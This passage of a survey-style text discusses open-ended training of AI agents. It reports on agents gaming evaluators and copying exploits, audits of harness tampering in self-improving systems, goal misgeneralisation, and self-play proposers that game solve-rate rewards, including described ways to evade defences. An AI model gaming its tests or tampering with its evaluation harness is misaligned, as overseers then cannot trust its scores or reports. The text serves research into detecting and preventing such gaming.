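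Whether an agent cheats also depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Hu and colleagues found almost the opposite ranking for older models from Anthropic and OpenAI. After seeing three solutions from an agent that had learned to bypass the evaluator, Claude Opus 4.7 did the same in 51.5% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.8%. But GPT-5.5 went on to use the exploit in 14.5% of cases where its first attempt failed and it received feedback.

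Vaid's design favours cheating, because no honest solution can pass. Hu and colleagues derived a formula that shows why this matters. Suppose that each agent sees k solutions that passed the evaluator, and that a small share x of all such solutions are gamed. An agent then has a chance of about kx of seeing one. Let θ₁ be the probability that an agent games the test after seeing exactly one gamed solution, and u₀ the probability that it passes without seeing any. The share of gamed solutions in the next round is then about Rx, where

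R = kθ₁ ÷ u₀

Gaming spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. With k = 5 and θ₁ = 0.1, R is about 0.6 on easy tasks, where 80% of honest attempts pass, but 2 on hard tasks, where only 25% do. Honest successes make up a larger share of passing attempts on easy tasks, so the same agents can suppress an exploit there and spread it on hard tasks. In several of the experiments on hard tasks, gaming persisted after the original source had left. With one model, it became more common as the code accumulated more persuasive comments justifying the exploit.

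### Transmission as well as inheritance

None of the agents in Vaid's experiments reproduced, and their weights never changed. In a population under selection, agents could acquire traits by copying one another as well as by inheritance. In the Price equation, selection contributes to the covariance term, and copying contributes to the transmission term because descendants acquire a trait that their parents lacked.

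A shortcut can spread quickly when selection is combined with copying. In the earlier example, selection alone takes about sixteen rounds to spread a shortcut from one agent in twenty to half the population, and almost thirty to reach nine tenths. Suppose that after each round of selection, every agent without the shortcut also looks at the work of one other agent, chosen at random, and adopts any shortcut it sees with a probability of 0.3. The shortcut then reaches half the population in seven rounds and nine tenths in eleven.

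Exploits are also harder to remove when they can spread between lineages. If an exploit passes only from parent to child, developers can remove it by deleting the agent that first used it and all of its descendants. But once agents can read each other's work, unrelated lineages may carry it too. In the Mendel Gödel Machine, for example, an agent can compare its attempt with one from another lineage before it edits itself. This is meant to spread useful techniques, but it could also spread exploits.

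How much cheating carries over to later agents depends on what earlier agents pass on. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. But Hu and colleagues found that exploits spread through a shared memory that stored whole solutions and their results.

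### The roles of selection and leaks

Most of these exploits required a leak but not selection. Wahi's agents read the stored answers without having been selected to do so, and they could not do it in a clean workspace. Selection mattered more for the Darwin Gödel Machine's log and the memorising compiler. In both cases, an exploit outscored legitimate solutions from the same run, so what would otherwise have been one odd result among many became the system's top-ranked solution. Programs that generate training tasks can exploit their own rewards in a similar way.

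The cases above are mostly striking examples, which give little evidence of how often exploits occur. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) had a language model inspect the code changes in published runs of five systems for edits that undermined how a system ran, scored, selected or recorded its agents. The model flagged at least one such edit in 63.1% of rounds for the Darwin Gödel Machine, 73.6% for its successor Hyperagents, and 18.3% for AFlow, which searches for good workflows. Many of the flagged edits persisted in the best agent's lineage.

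These figures probably overstate gaming. The categories include faults such as incomplete records, and an edit can count even if it did not raise the score. Among edits the researchers planted, the auditor found 74.9% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a round of ten harmless edits would produce at least one false alarm 48% of the time if the errors were independent. Ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms, because the planted harmless ones were designed to resemble tampering. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains on SWE-bench also carried over to Polyglot, despite any faults in its code.

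Testing agents outside the system that trained them gives better evidence of a tendency to reward hack. In *ANCHOR*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that set their own tasks and learn from solving them. They measured resistance to reward hacking on a separate benchmark before and after this training. Resistance fell in five of the six models, for example from 56.1% to 29.3% in one small Qwen model, and rose slightly in the sixth. When another language model gave feedback throughout the training, the same Qwen model ended at 53.7%. Because the benchmark was separate, a leak in the training tests cannot directly explain the fall, which suggests that the training changed how the models behave. But these models learned through updates to their weights, so the result may not hold for selection among agents. In one group of research agents, reward hacking became less common under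 selection.

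## Choosing training tasks by regret or learnability

An agent that never encounters a locked door has no reason to learn to use a key, and selecting among many such agents won't find one that can. Open-ended training therefore uses a second measure to choose which tasks the agents practise. XLand's filter used a few hand-written conditions. Many other systems give each candidate task a single score and train on the highest-scoring ones. If that score stops tracking what agents can usefully learn, the whole population practises the wrong tasks.

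### Why a task designer should not earn reward for failure

The simplest policy is to train on random tasks, but these are often too easy. For example, walls scattered at random rarely form a real maze. An alternative is to use a task designer, a program that sets the tasks and earns reward whenever the agent fails. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) describes how such a designer walls off the goal. No agent can solve that maze, so it earns the designer the highest possible reward and teaches the agent nothing.

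They proposed to reward the task designer for regret instead, which is the gap between the best achievable return on a task and the return the agent gets:

Regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ)

Here θ is the task, π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), π* is the best policy for that task, and U is the expected return. Three mazes show the difference, if the reward for failure is 1 minus the agent's return:

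| Maze | Best possible return | Agent's return | Reward for failure | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Winding but solvable | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Empty room | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Their system, PAIRED, estimates regret with a second agent. The task designer, which is also a trained model, builds a maze, and the main agent and the second agent each attempt it several times. The estimate is the second agent's best return minus the main agent's average return. The task designer and the second agent learn to raise this estimate, while the main agent learns to lower it. If the goal is walled off, neither agent can reach it, so the estimate is zero and the task designer earns no reward. Once the main agent has mastered simple mazes, the task designer has to build harder ones to earn reward.

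The attraction of regret is a guarantee. If training reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the main agent ends up with a minimax-regret policy:

π_MMR ∈ argmin_π max_θ Regret(π, θ)

A minimax-regret policy is one whose largest regret on any task is as small as possible. Dennis and colleagues prove that if some policy succeeds at every task where success is possible, a minimax-regret policy does too, provided that successes and failures earn clearly different rewards. Suppose every success earns a reward between 0.8 and 1 and every failure earns one between 0 and 0.1. A policy that succeeds wherever possible never has a regret above 0.2. A policy that fails at even one solvable task has a regret of at least 0.7 there, so it cannot be a minimax-regret policy.

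### Estimating regret

In a complex environment, nobody knows the best possible return. PAIRED uses a second agent's return as a stand-in, so if that agent fails at the same solvable tasks as the main agent, the estimated regret on those tasks is zero. Another method, FARR, trains a new agent to solve each candidate task. According to *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this requires a lot of compute, and when compute is fixed, better estimates mean fewer tasks to choose from.

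Many later systems score tasks using only the agent's own attempts. Prioritised level replay (PLR) generates random tasks, scores them and stores the highest-scoring ones for further training. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the stored tasks. Both methods usually use one of two estimates of regret, each of which depends on V, the agent's own prediction of the reward still to come.

Positive value loss (PVL) is

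PVL = (1/T) Σ_t max(0, Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k−t) δ_k), with δ_k = r_k + γV(o_{k+1}) − V(o_k)

T is the length of the episode, and r_k and o_k are the reward and the agent's observation at step k. The term δ_k measures how much better step k went than the agent predicted, and the constants γ and λ reduce the weight of later steps. PVL averages the positive surprises and counts the negative ones as zero.

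Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) is

MaxMC = (1/T) Σ_t (R_max − V(o_t))

where R_max is the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the task.

MaxMC and PVL can both mislead. Suppose an agent always solves one task, for a return of 1, but its predicted returns average 0.6. MaxMC scores this task 0.4, although the true regret is zero. A second task is solvable, but the agent has never solved it and predicts a return of 0. MaxMC scores it zero because R_max is zero, and PVL does too because the agent has never done better than predicted. The true regret for this task is 1. A system that chose tasks by these scores would keep training the agent on the task it has already mastered.

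### What the estimates followed in practice

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked whether this happens in JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot with a range sensor finds its way past obstacles. They collected 2,500 tasks, spread evenly over ten bins by how often the best agent trained with PLR and MaxMC solved them. Then they ran the agent on these tasks again and compared the estimates with its success rate.

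Neither MaxMC nor PVL reliably picked out the tasks that the agent could solve only some of the time. MaxMC rose slightly with success rate, whereas true regret falls as success rises on solvable tasks that an agent either passes or fails. PVL was somewhat higher for tasks of middling difficulty, but it was so noisy that many mastered tasks scored just as high. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the estimates fail because the robot sees only part of its surroundings and cannot predict well how an episode will end.

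They replaced the estimates with learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a task. p is the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. Learnability peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5, drops to 0.09 at p = 0.9, and is zero for tasks the agent always or never solves. Other researchers had already shown that, in two simple learning settings, choosing the task with the highest p(1 − p) gives the largest expected improvement at each step.

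In JaxNav, the new method tried the agent on 5,000 random tasks, kept the 100 with the highest learnability, trained on those for 50 updates and then started again. The contents of the task stores, averaged over training, show how different the practice was:

| Method | Average success rate | Median success rate | Average learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR with PVL | 85% | 96% | 0.01 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 84% | 98% | 0.02 |
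| ACCEL with PVL | 94% | 95% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 100% | 0.01 |
| Sampling by learnability | 59% | 61% | 0.22 |

The older methods mostly stored tasks that the agent could already solve. The agent trained by learnability had an average success rate of 69% on purely random tasks. This comparison is loose because the agents differ and some random tasks are impossible, but it gives no evidence that the regret estimates were finding hard tasks.

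### Testing agents on their own worst tasks

A minimax-regret agent is supposed to have no bad failures, so an average score is a poor test of it. Rutherford and colleagues gave each agent ten attempts at each of 10,000 random tasks known to be solvable. They then reran each agent on the tasks where it had done worst, for instance the worst 1%, and reported only the new results.

The fresh runs matter because picking the tasks with the lowest scores also picks out bad luck, a reversed winner's curse. If an agent's true success rate were 80% on all 10,000 tasks and it tried each one ten times, it would still solve about 330 of them five times or fewer. A report based on the first runs would present these tasks as serious weaknesses when the agent had only been unlucky.

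All the training methods gave similar results over the full set of JaxNav tasks, but agents trained on tasks chosen by learnability were clearly better on the tasks where agents did worst. In Minigrid, a standard set of grid mazes, most methods also did about equally well on human-designed mazes, and their results again differed on the tasks where agents did worst. In the multi-robot version of JaxNav, PLR and ACCEL did no better than training on random tasks.

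The researchers also trained an agent on the tasks with the highest failure rate, 1 − p, drawn only from tasks known to be solvable, which comes close to using true regret. This was the only other method that matched learnability both on the worst tasks and on a hand-designed test set. So true regret was a good way to choose tasks in JaxNav, and the problem was the estimates of it. When unsolvable tasks weren't excluded, the same rule did badly because it chose them.

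Learnability applies only where an attempt either succeeds or fails, and measuring p takes many extra attempts. It also gives a score of zero to both impossible tasks and solvable ones that the agent has not yet managed. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) tested learnability on mazes that contain a key and a locked door. The agent can walk around the door in most random mazes of this kind, so only a few require the key. Agents trained on mazes sampled by learnability did poorly on test mazes where they had to unlock the door. The researchers suggest that the final outcome of an attempt carries too little information when a small group of tasks is much harder than the rest.

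### When high regret teaches nothing

Even exact regret can select useless tasks. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) gives an example with two kinds of maze. In a T-shaped maze, the goal is to the left or the right, and the agent cannot see which. The reward is 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. The agent can only guess, so its average reward is at best 0, while a policy that suited that particular maze would get 1. The regret is therefore 1, and more training cannot reduce it. The ordinary mazes are learnable, but their reward is at most 0.9, so their regret never exceeds 0.9 and selecting for the highest regret favors the T-shaped mazes.

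A task designer that maximises regret will eventually set only the T-shaped mazes. The guarantee that regret will not exceed 1 on any task still holds, but it is almost useless, because even an agent that fails every ordinary maze meets it. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

Experiments that used exact regret confirmed this. PLR trained the agent almost entirely on T-shaped mazes, and the agent did poorly on ordinary ones. In another game, the agent had to pull the one correct lever out of 64. Sometimes it could see the answer, and sometimes the answer was hidden and all rewards were ten times as large. Guessing at a hidden answer has a regret of about 19.7, while the regret with a visible answer is at most 2. PLR therefore trained the agent almost only on hidden answers, and the agent also failed when the answer was visible.

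Their remedy, ReMiDi, solves the problem in stages. Once the agent has reached the lowest possible regret on the worst tasks, ReMiDi holds the agent's behaviour on those tasks roughly constant, removes them and repeats the process on tasks that the agent can tell apart from them. Agents trained with ReMiDi solved every lever task with a visible answer. The method requires knowing which sequences of observations each task can produce, which is impractical in most worlds.

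Beukman and colleagues built these settings to show the problem, and they acknowledge that it had seldom appeared in earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that a single policy could often do well at every task. Another is that irreducible regret does less harm when regret is estimated poorly. If the second reason is right, inaccurate estimates had partly hidden a flaw in the target, and better estimates could make that flaw more harmful.

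Learnability has the same problem. An agent that guesses at random in a T-shaped maze has a success rate p of one half, so its learnability score, p(1 − p), stays at its maximum throughout training. The formula measures how inconsistent an agent's results are, which can be due to either half-learned skill or luck.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still lists misestimated regret as a fundamental challenge. It describes two errors, giving too much weight to tasks where the agent fails by chance and too little to tasks that would teach it something.

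Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, added two quantities to PVL. They train a model to predict what the agent will observe next, and they add its error to the estimate:

estimated regret = PVL + w × prediction error

The reasoning is that an agent can lose reward because it misjudges how the world will respond, and PVL does not measure this error directly. The second quantity, co-learnability, is the average fall in estimated difficulty across the tasks practised in the next round. A task gets credit if other tasks become easier after the agent trains on it.

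After 10,000 updates, agents trained with TRACED solved 66% of attempts on twelve unseen mazes. ACCEL's agents solved 54% after 10,000 updates and 60% after 20,000, and PLR's solved 65% after 20,000, so TRACED's main gain is in speed. In JaxNav with several robots, TRACED did about as well as sampling by learnability, though that comparison used only three runs and a shorter training period.

The solve rate depends heavily on the weight w. In a separate comparison, it averaged 60% with w = 0, 70% with w = 1 and 7% with w = 100. When prediction error dominates, the system presumably favours tasks that are hard to predict, whether or not the agent can learn anything from them. Prediction error is a useful proxy as a small correction, but making it the main target sharply lowers the solve rate, which is the pattern Goodhart's law describes.

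Mead and colleagues started from a different fault in PVL. Hard tasks tend to go worse than the agent predicted, and PVL counts those shortfalls as zero. Their estimate, maximised negative advantage, compares what the agent achieved with the best outcome its own predictions suggested along the way. If an agent expects 0.8 at some point but ends with 0.2, the shortfall raises the task's score. In the mazes with a key and a door, PLR did extremely badly with PVL or MaxMC and much better with the new estimate.

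Overconfident predictions would give impossible tasks high scores too, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any task the agent has never solved. This brings back part of the earlier problem, since a solvable task gets no priority until the agent solves it once by luck.

### Competent agents with the wrong goal

An agent can also learn every skill it needs but use those skills for the wrong purpose, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so a mouse that has learned to go to the cheese behaves and scores like one that has learned to go to the corner. When the cheese is somewhere else, the second mouse still runs skilfully to the corner.

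It is a kind of shortcut, but a test of skill can easily miss it, because the mouse navigates well. The difference shows only in "telling" tasks, where an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly and still fall well short on the right one. If training contains no telling tasks, the score can't be used to tell the two goals apart. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes this precise. If two goals have the same best behaviour in every training situation but diverge sharply elsewhere, a process that may return any capable agent may return one with the wrong goal.

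Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what happens when telling tasks are rare but present. They use four numbers, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

- α is the share of telling tasks in training.
- β is the share of telling tasks in later use.
- C is a loss that an agent with the wrong goal can exceed on every telling task.
- ε is the tolerance of the optimisation, meaning that training finds some policy whose result is within ε of the best.

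Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises the average return. If α ≤ ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average return in training, but pursues the wrong goal perfectly in later use and loses more than βC of the true return there. In training, pursuing the wrong goal loses no return on tasks that are not telling and at most 1 on each telling task. Telling tasks make up a share α of training, so the average loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance ε. With α = 1%, ε = 2%, β = 90% and C = 0.8, the agent loses at most 0.01 on average in training and more than 0.72 in later use.

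The theorem shows that such a policy can pass, but it doesn't show that training will find it. The same arithmetic applies when developers select agents from a population. If only 1% of the validation tasks distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, an agent with the wrong goal scores at most one percentage point below an agent with the intended goal, and sampling error can easily hide that difference.

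Their second theorem concerns minimax regret. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum comes within ε of the best average return on every mix of tasks from the task space. If the agent can see which task it faces, some policy is optimal on all of them, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on each task, and therefore on any mix. The mouse that runs to the corner has large regret in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so its worst-case regret is large however rare those mazes are.

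The guarantee weakens if the agent cannot see everything that matters. The tolerance then grows by the unavoidable regret on the worst mix of tasks minus the unavoidable regret in actual use. With the T-shaped mazes in the task space and only ordinary mazes in use, that difference is 1. The maximum reward in an ordinary maze is 0.9, so the theorem would hold even if the agent failed completely.

### How well regret prevented the wrong goal

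Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in the second it was usually on a dish, so an agent could learn to go to the corner or the dish instead of the cheese. In the third, the mouse had to collect keys and use them to open chests. Keys were scarce in most training mazes, so an agent could learn to value keys for their own sake and waste time gathering them where they were plentiful. The share of training mazes that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with comparison runs at zero and 100%.

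Agents trained on random mazes learned the wrong goal in the corner and key worlds unless at least about 10% of the mazes distinguished it from the intended goal. In the dish world, 1% was enough to prevent this. The failing agents still did well on ordinary mazes and were good at reaching the corner or the dish, so they had not simply failed to learn.

Training by regret usually needed far fewer telling mazes. In the corner world, a 1% share was enough for every version tested. As the theory predicts, the task designer found the rare telling mazes and used them much more often than random selection would. The strongest version combined ACCEL with the exact best return for each maze, calculated by a graph algorithm. It succeeded in all three worlds at every share of telling mazes above zero.

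That version relies on knowledge that developers seldom have. Results were worse when the best possible return was estimated from the highest return achieved so far, and in the key world ACCEL did worse than random training. The mazes there that could reveal a wrong goal had few chests, so the agent seldom achieved a high return in them by luck. This made the estimates of the best return and the regret too low, so the task designer no longer favoured those mazes. Even agents that mostly pursued the right goal sometimes failed when the cheese was in certain positions.

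The task designer must also be able to produce tasks that distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one. When training contained no such tasks and ACCEL's edits could not move the cheese, the agents learned the wrong goal. When the edits could move the cheese, ACCEL prevented this failure even when it started with no such mazes. Rewarding the task designer for low returns did not solve the problem, because agents trained that way did not become competent at anything.

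Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test learnability, and its formula gives some reason for doubt. A mouse that always runs to the corner never finds cheese that lies off its route, so in those mazes p is zero and so is p(1 − p), while regret is at its highest. Selecting by learnability would begin to favour such mazes only after the mouse had found the cheese a few times by accident.

The theorems and the experiments both assume that the reward is correct on the rare tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that in practice reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. Training by regret could then do harm. Suppose a bug rewards the mouse for touching a certain wall in one maze out of a thousand. An agent trained on random mazes would rarely encounter the bug and would lose little reward by ignoring it. A task designer that selects mazes with high regret would find that maze, because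 the agent is missing a reward it could have had, and would keep assigning that maze until the agent learned to touch the wall.

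## Task generators rewarded for difficulty or novelty

Most methods based on regret or learnability choose from tasks generated randomly or through small edits. In many newer systems, developers train a language model to write tasks that earn it a reward. The model can write anything its format allows, including tasks that earn the reward but teach nothing.

### Self-play between a proposer and a solver

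In this form of self-play, a proposer writes a task, a solver attempts it several times, and a program checks the answers. The solver earns reward for correct answers, while the proposer's reward usually depends on the solve rate s, the share of attempts that succeed. Often a single language model plays both roles with different instructions.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to software repair. The proposer explores a real code repository, breaks part of it, and deletes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug. It also writes the script that runs the tests and the program that reads their results. Automatic checks confirm that the tests pass on the original code, that some fail on the broken code, and that every changed file contributes to the bug. The solver then sees the broken code and the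 missing tests, and must make all the tests pass. An invalid bug earns the proposer −1. A valid one earns −0.8 if all eight of the solver's attempts succeed or all fail, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise, where s is the fraction that succeed.

Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, trained agents for simulated households and phone-style apps. Their proposer has to carry out its own task first, which shows that the task is possible. The difficulty part of its reward is 1 − |2s − 1|. The table compares both rewards with learnability:

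| Attempts solved | Self-play SWE-RL | Explorer-Zero | Learnability, s(1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | −0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 7 of 8 | −0.58 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 8 of 8 | −0.80 | 0 | 0 |

Self-play can work well. Training a model on bugs it made itself raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. This also beat training in the same repositories with human-written issue descriptions and tests.

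The solve rate contributed little to this. Wei and colleagues found that rewarding the proposer only for passing the validity checks worked almost as well. They suspect that the proposer can learn too little about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number. For example, if a bug has a true solve rate of 26%, all eight attempts will fail 9% of the time, and the proposer will then receive the same penalty as for an impossible bug.

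The validity checks may matter more than the reward. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) compares seven combinations of rewards and filtering, using a solver that predicts what a short program will print. Without a filter on the proposed tasks, training collapsed irreversibly under every reward design. Giving the proposer access to the true answers sped up the collapse if the solver's reward wasn't based on them too.

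### The coin-flip task

A task can pass a validity check and still be useless. Suppose the proposer writes a test that ignores the solver's answer and passes at random half the time. The success rate is 0.5 whatever the solver does, so learnability stays at its maximum of 0.25.

Even rare coin-flip tasks can therefore fill a store of training tasks. Suppose a store holds the 100 tasks with the highest learnability, and five new coin-flip tasks appear by accident each round. Ordinary tasks leave the store as the solver learns them, but coin-flip tasks can't be learned and stay, so after 20 rounds the store contains nothing else. The T-shaped mazes had the same property, but somebody had to put them in the task space, whereas a trained proposer can write any number of coin-flip tasks itself.

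Changing the formula does not help, because any reward that depends only on the solve rate is highest at some particular rate. In self-play SWE-RL, a valid bug with a true solve rate of p has an expected reward of

R(p) = 1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

which peaks at a p of about 0.26. (Wei and colleagues give a rounder figure of 0.2.) A proposer that can fix the solve rate at this value, whatever the solver does, has what they call a dominant strategy. In an appendix, they work through the obvious defences and how a clever proposer could get past each one:

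- If developers require repeatable results, the test can compute a pseudo-random number from the text of the solution. The same code then always gets the same result, but different solutions still pass at the chosen rate.
- If the original code has to pass, the test can make an exception for it.
- If the proposer cannot touch the tests, it can put the random failure into the code itself and scramble the whole codebase so that the solver cannot find it.

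In the last case, the strategy is not strictly dominant because the solver could still lower its own success rate, though it has no reason to. Wei and colleagues see no easy way to rule out such behaviour while the proposer can write arbitrary code. They add that a proposer unaware of its own situation might never come up with it, however intelligent it was.

A proposer that can't write code might get a similar effect by writing a vague instruction. If two outcomes fit the instruction equally well but only one counts as success, the solver has to guess. Explorer-Zero's filter rejects instructions that name objects the proposer never encountered, but an instruction that leaves out necessary details could still pass.

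### Harder in only one way

The appendix also describes a "tunnel-vision" challenger, which sets real tasks but varies only one thing about them. If the solver finds long multiplication difficult, the challenger can keep adding digits. It can also chain tasks together and require the solver to get all of them right. If the solver succeeds at each link 80% of the time, a chain of six has a solve rate of 26%. To keep the solve rate near 26%, the challenger needs 13 links once the solver reaches 90%, and about 135 at 99%. The challenger's reward stays near its maximum throughout, while the solver gains less and less from practising the same skill.

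This is a more realistic worry than the coin flip, because a proposer can drift into it without any insight into the reward. Milder forms already occur. When Wei and colleagues asked for bugs without further instructions, the proposer tended to make one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Training worked better when they told it to remove large pieces of code or undo old fixes from the repository's history. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a "diversity illusion" in self-play on reasoning problems, where the questions look varied but need nearly the same skills, or the proposer returns to old patterns after a few rounds. Adding a memory of past questions and a skill-based measure of diversity made the gains last longer.

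Wei and colleagues propose three mitigations:

1. Ground the proposer in large and varied real data, such as many code repositories.
2. Keep it close to its original instructions, and stop self-play before it reaches the tunnel-vision strategy.
3. Do not use self-play to improve natural language without continued grounding in human language, because the two roles could drift into a private shorthand.

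The first two restrain the proposer without changing what earns it reward, so they rely on training ending before the exploit appears. Their own experiment suggests that the solve-rate term adds almost nothing. If so, developers could drop it, which would also remove the incentive to control the solve rate. That result comes from runs of only 150 training steps, though, and a proposer that earns reward for any valid bug might settle on easy ones in a longer run.

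Extra reward terms can create new exploits. Explorer-Zero also rewards its proposer for each subtask it declares and each type of action it uses, so padding a task with irrelevant steps could raise the reward. Liu and colleagues checked for such padding, and their results suggest that the subtask bonus worked as intended. The number of declared subtasks rose from about 0.8 to 2.3 during training, but proposers with the bonus acted for about as long as those without it, and more of their actions contributed to the final task. A filter also rejected duplicate subtasks.

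### Rewarding tasks for the direction of learning

Two tasks with the same solve rate can teach very different things. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a reward that tries to capture the difference. For each proposed task with a verified solution, it uses the gradient of the solver's loss, which shows how training on that solution would change the solver's weights. It compares this with the gradient g_ref for a set of reference problems that represent the skills the developers want. If the solver takes a small training step of size η on the task, its loss on the reference problems falls by approximately

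η⟨g, g_ref⟩

where g is the task's gradient and the brackets denote the inner product. The inner product also grows when g is merely long, so CompassPlay rewards the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which depends only on direction.

In coding self-play, CompassPlay's reference was a set of 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw. Averaged over three runs, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 58.4% on coding benchmarks and 50.4% on mathematics, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% under a difficulty reward of 1 − s. These gains are modest, and the mathematics results varied by almost three points between runs. Each CompassPlay step also takes about a third longer, and when both methods get 69 GPU-hours, the leads shrink to 1.0 and 0.7 points. A single run that trained only the solver scored 48.0% on mathematics, so the difficulty reward again showed little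 benefit there.

The reward failed when the proposer could see the reference. In a second experiment, the models worked in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and had to write a related one. The proof of the original theorem supplied the reference gradient. The best way to match that gradient is to repeat the theorem, and by iteration 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies. An audit at iteration 39 found that 77.5% were exact copies except for names and spacing, compared with 0.3% under the difficulty reward.

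The remedy was to multiply the cosine by a novelty factor, 1 − J, where J is the number of distinct symbols the two statements share divided by the number that appear in either. Near-copies fell below 0.5% and stayed there from iteration 60 to 150. The solver reached the difficulty method's final total of 2,010 proved theorems with 40% fewer GPU-hours, although it finished only 21 theorems ahead.

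Novelty was no use as a target on its own. Compared with the difficulty reward, and averaged over iterations 15 to 115, the solver had proved this many more theorems:

| Proposer's reward | Extra theorems proved | Near-copies at iteration 115 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment only | +3.1 | 71% |
| Novelty only | −7.9 | 0% |
| Alignment × novelty | +13.6 | 0% |

Each row is a single run, so the small differences may be noise. Even so, a proposer that mostly copied did no worse than one rewarded for difficulty.

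The novelty factor is a proxy too. The statements a + b = b + a and x + y = y + x share two of their six distinct symbols, so a pure renaming scores 0.67 for novelty. The proposer seems not to have exploited this, since only 1.0% of proposals were pure renamings in an audit at iteration 40.

### Predicting difficulty without running the solver

Measuring a solve rate is slow when one attempt at a software task takes tens of minutes. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced the solver with a learned predictor. As a one-time step, they had a solver attempt each task in a large generated batch eight times, and labelled as useful the tasks it solved one, two or three times. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input, to recognise useful tasks. During training, the task generator earned reward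 for tasks that the probe rated highly. The activations came from a frozen copy of the generator, so the generator could not raise its reward by changing how it represented a task.

The probes were weak, with balanced accuracy between 59% and 66%, where guessing gives 50%. They still roughly doubled the share of useful tasks, as measured afterwards with real solver runs. For coding puzzles and a 3-billion-parameter solver, the share rose from 10.1% to 20.0%. A generator trained on real solver results reached 14.0% and needed more than twice as many solver attempts.

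Optimising against the probe also narrowed the tasks. About 74% of the coding puzzles were about sorting, whereas the most common topic before training had a share of 32%. A penalty for moving away from the original generator limited the narrowing but also lowered the yield of useful tasks. Wolf and colleagues then tried two other remedies. One used two probes and rewarded each task by the lower of their scores, so that a task had to convince both. The other collected tasks that the first probe had wrongly rated as useful, together with tasks from the overrepresented topic in one version, and trained a second probe to reject them. The table shows the version that used only the first probe's mistakes:

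| Reward for the generator | Useful tasks | Share of most common topic |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 10.1% | 32% |
| One probe | 20.0% | 74% |
| Lower score of two probes | 17.3% | 69% |
| Lower score of first probe and corrective probe | 15.3% | 32% |

In a single run, the corrective probe restored the original variety but removed about half the gain. Used alone, the probe failed badly. The generator switched from the old topic to very easy string puzzles, and only 1.8% of its tasks were useful. A probe trained to detect one exploit evidently doesn't protect against others.

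In software repair, the generator also made many bugs too hard for the solver. On repositories it had not seen in training, the share of useful bugs rose from 9.8% to 19.6%, but the share the solver never fixed rose from 18% to 61%. All of these figures measure difficulty, so a task decided by a coin flip could count as useful.

### Why trivial variations count as new

Rewarding a task generator for learning progress, the recent change in an agent's success rate on a task, can discourage it from proposing tasks that amount to guessing coin flips. The true success rate on such a task never changes, so any apparent progress is sampling error. However, that error can be large, since the success rates from two sets of eight attempts would typically differ by about 25 percentage points.

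Learning progress does not distinguish a new skill from a slight variation on an old one. An agent that has learned to collect one piece of wood can go on to collect two, then three, then four, improving at each task in turn. Because each task differs from all the earlier ones, a novelty measure that counts any difference would reward this sequence indefinitely.

More sophisticated novelty measures still depend on what counts as a difference. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) describes a search for simulated worlds that keep producing new images. A vision-language model converts each image into a list of numbers, and a world scores well if its images differ from their closest earlier matches. The model is used in place of a human observer, so the search favours images to which the model assigns different numbers. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life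 Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) treats a rise of 0.009 in a similar score as an increase in open-endedness, but the rise shows only that the images became less alike by the model's measure.

### A language model as the judge of interest

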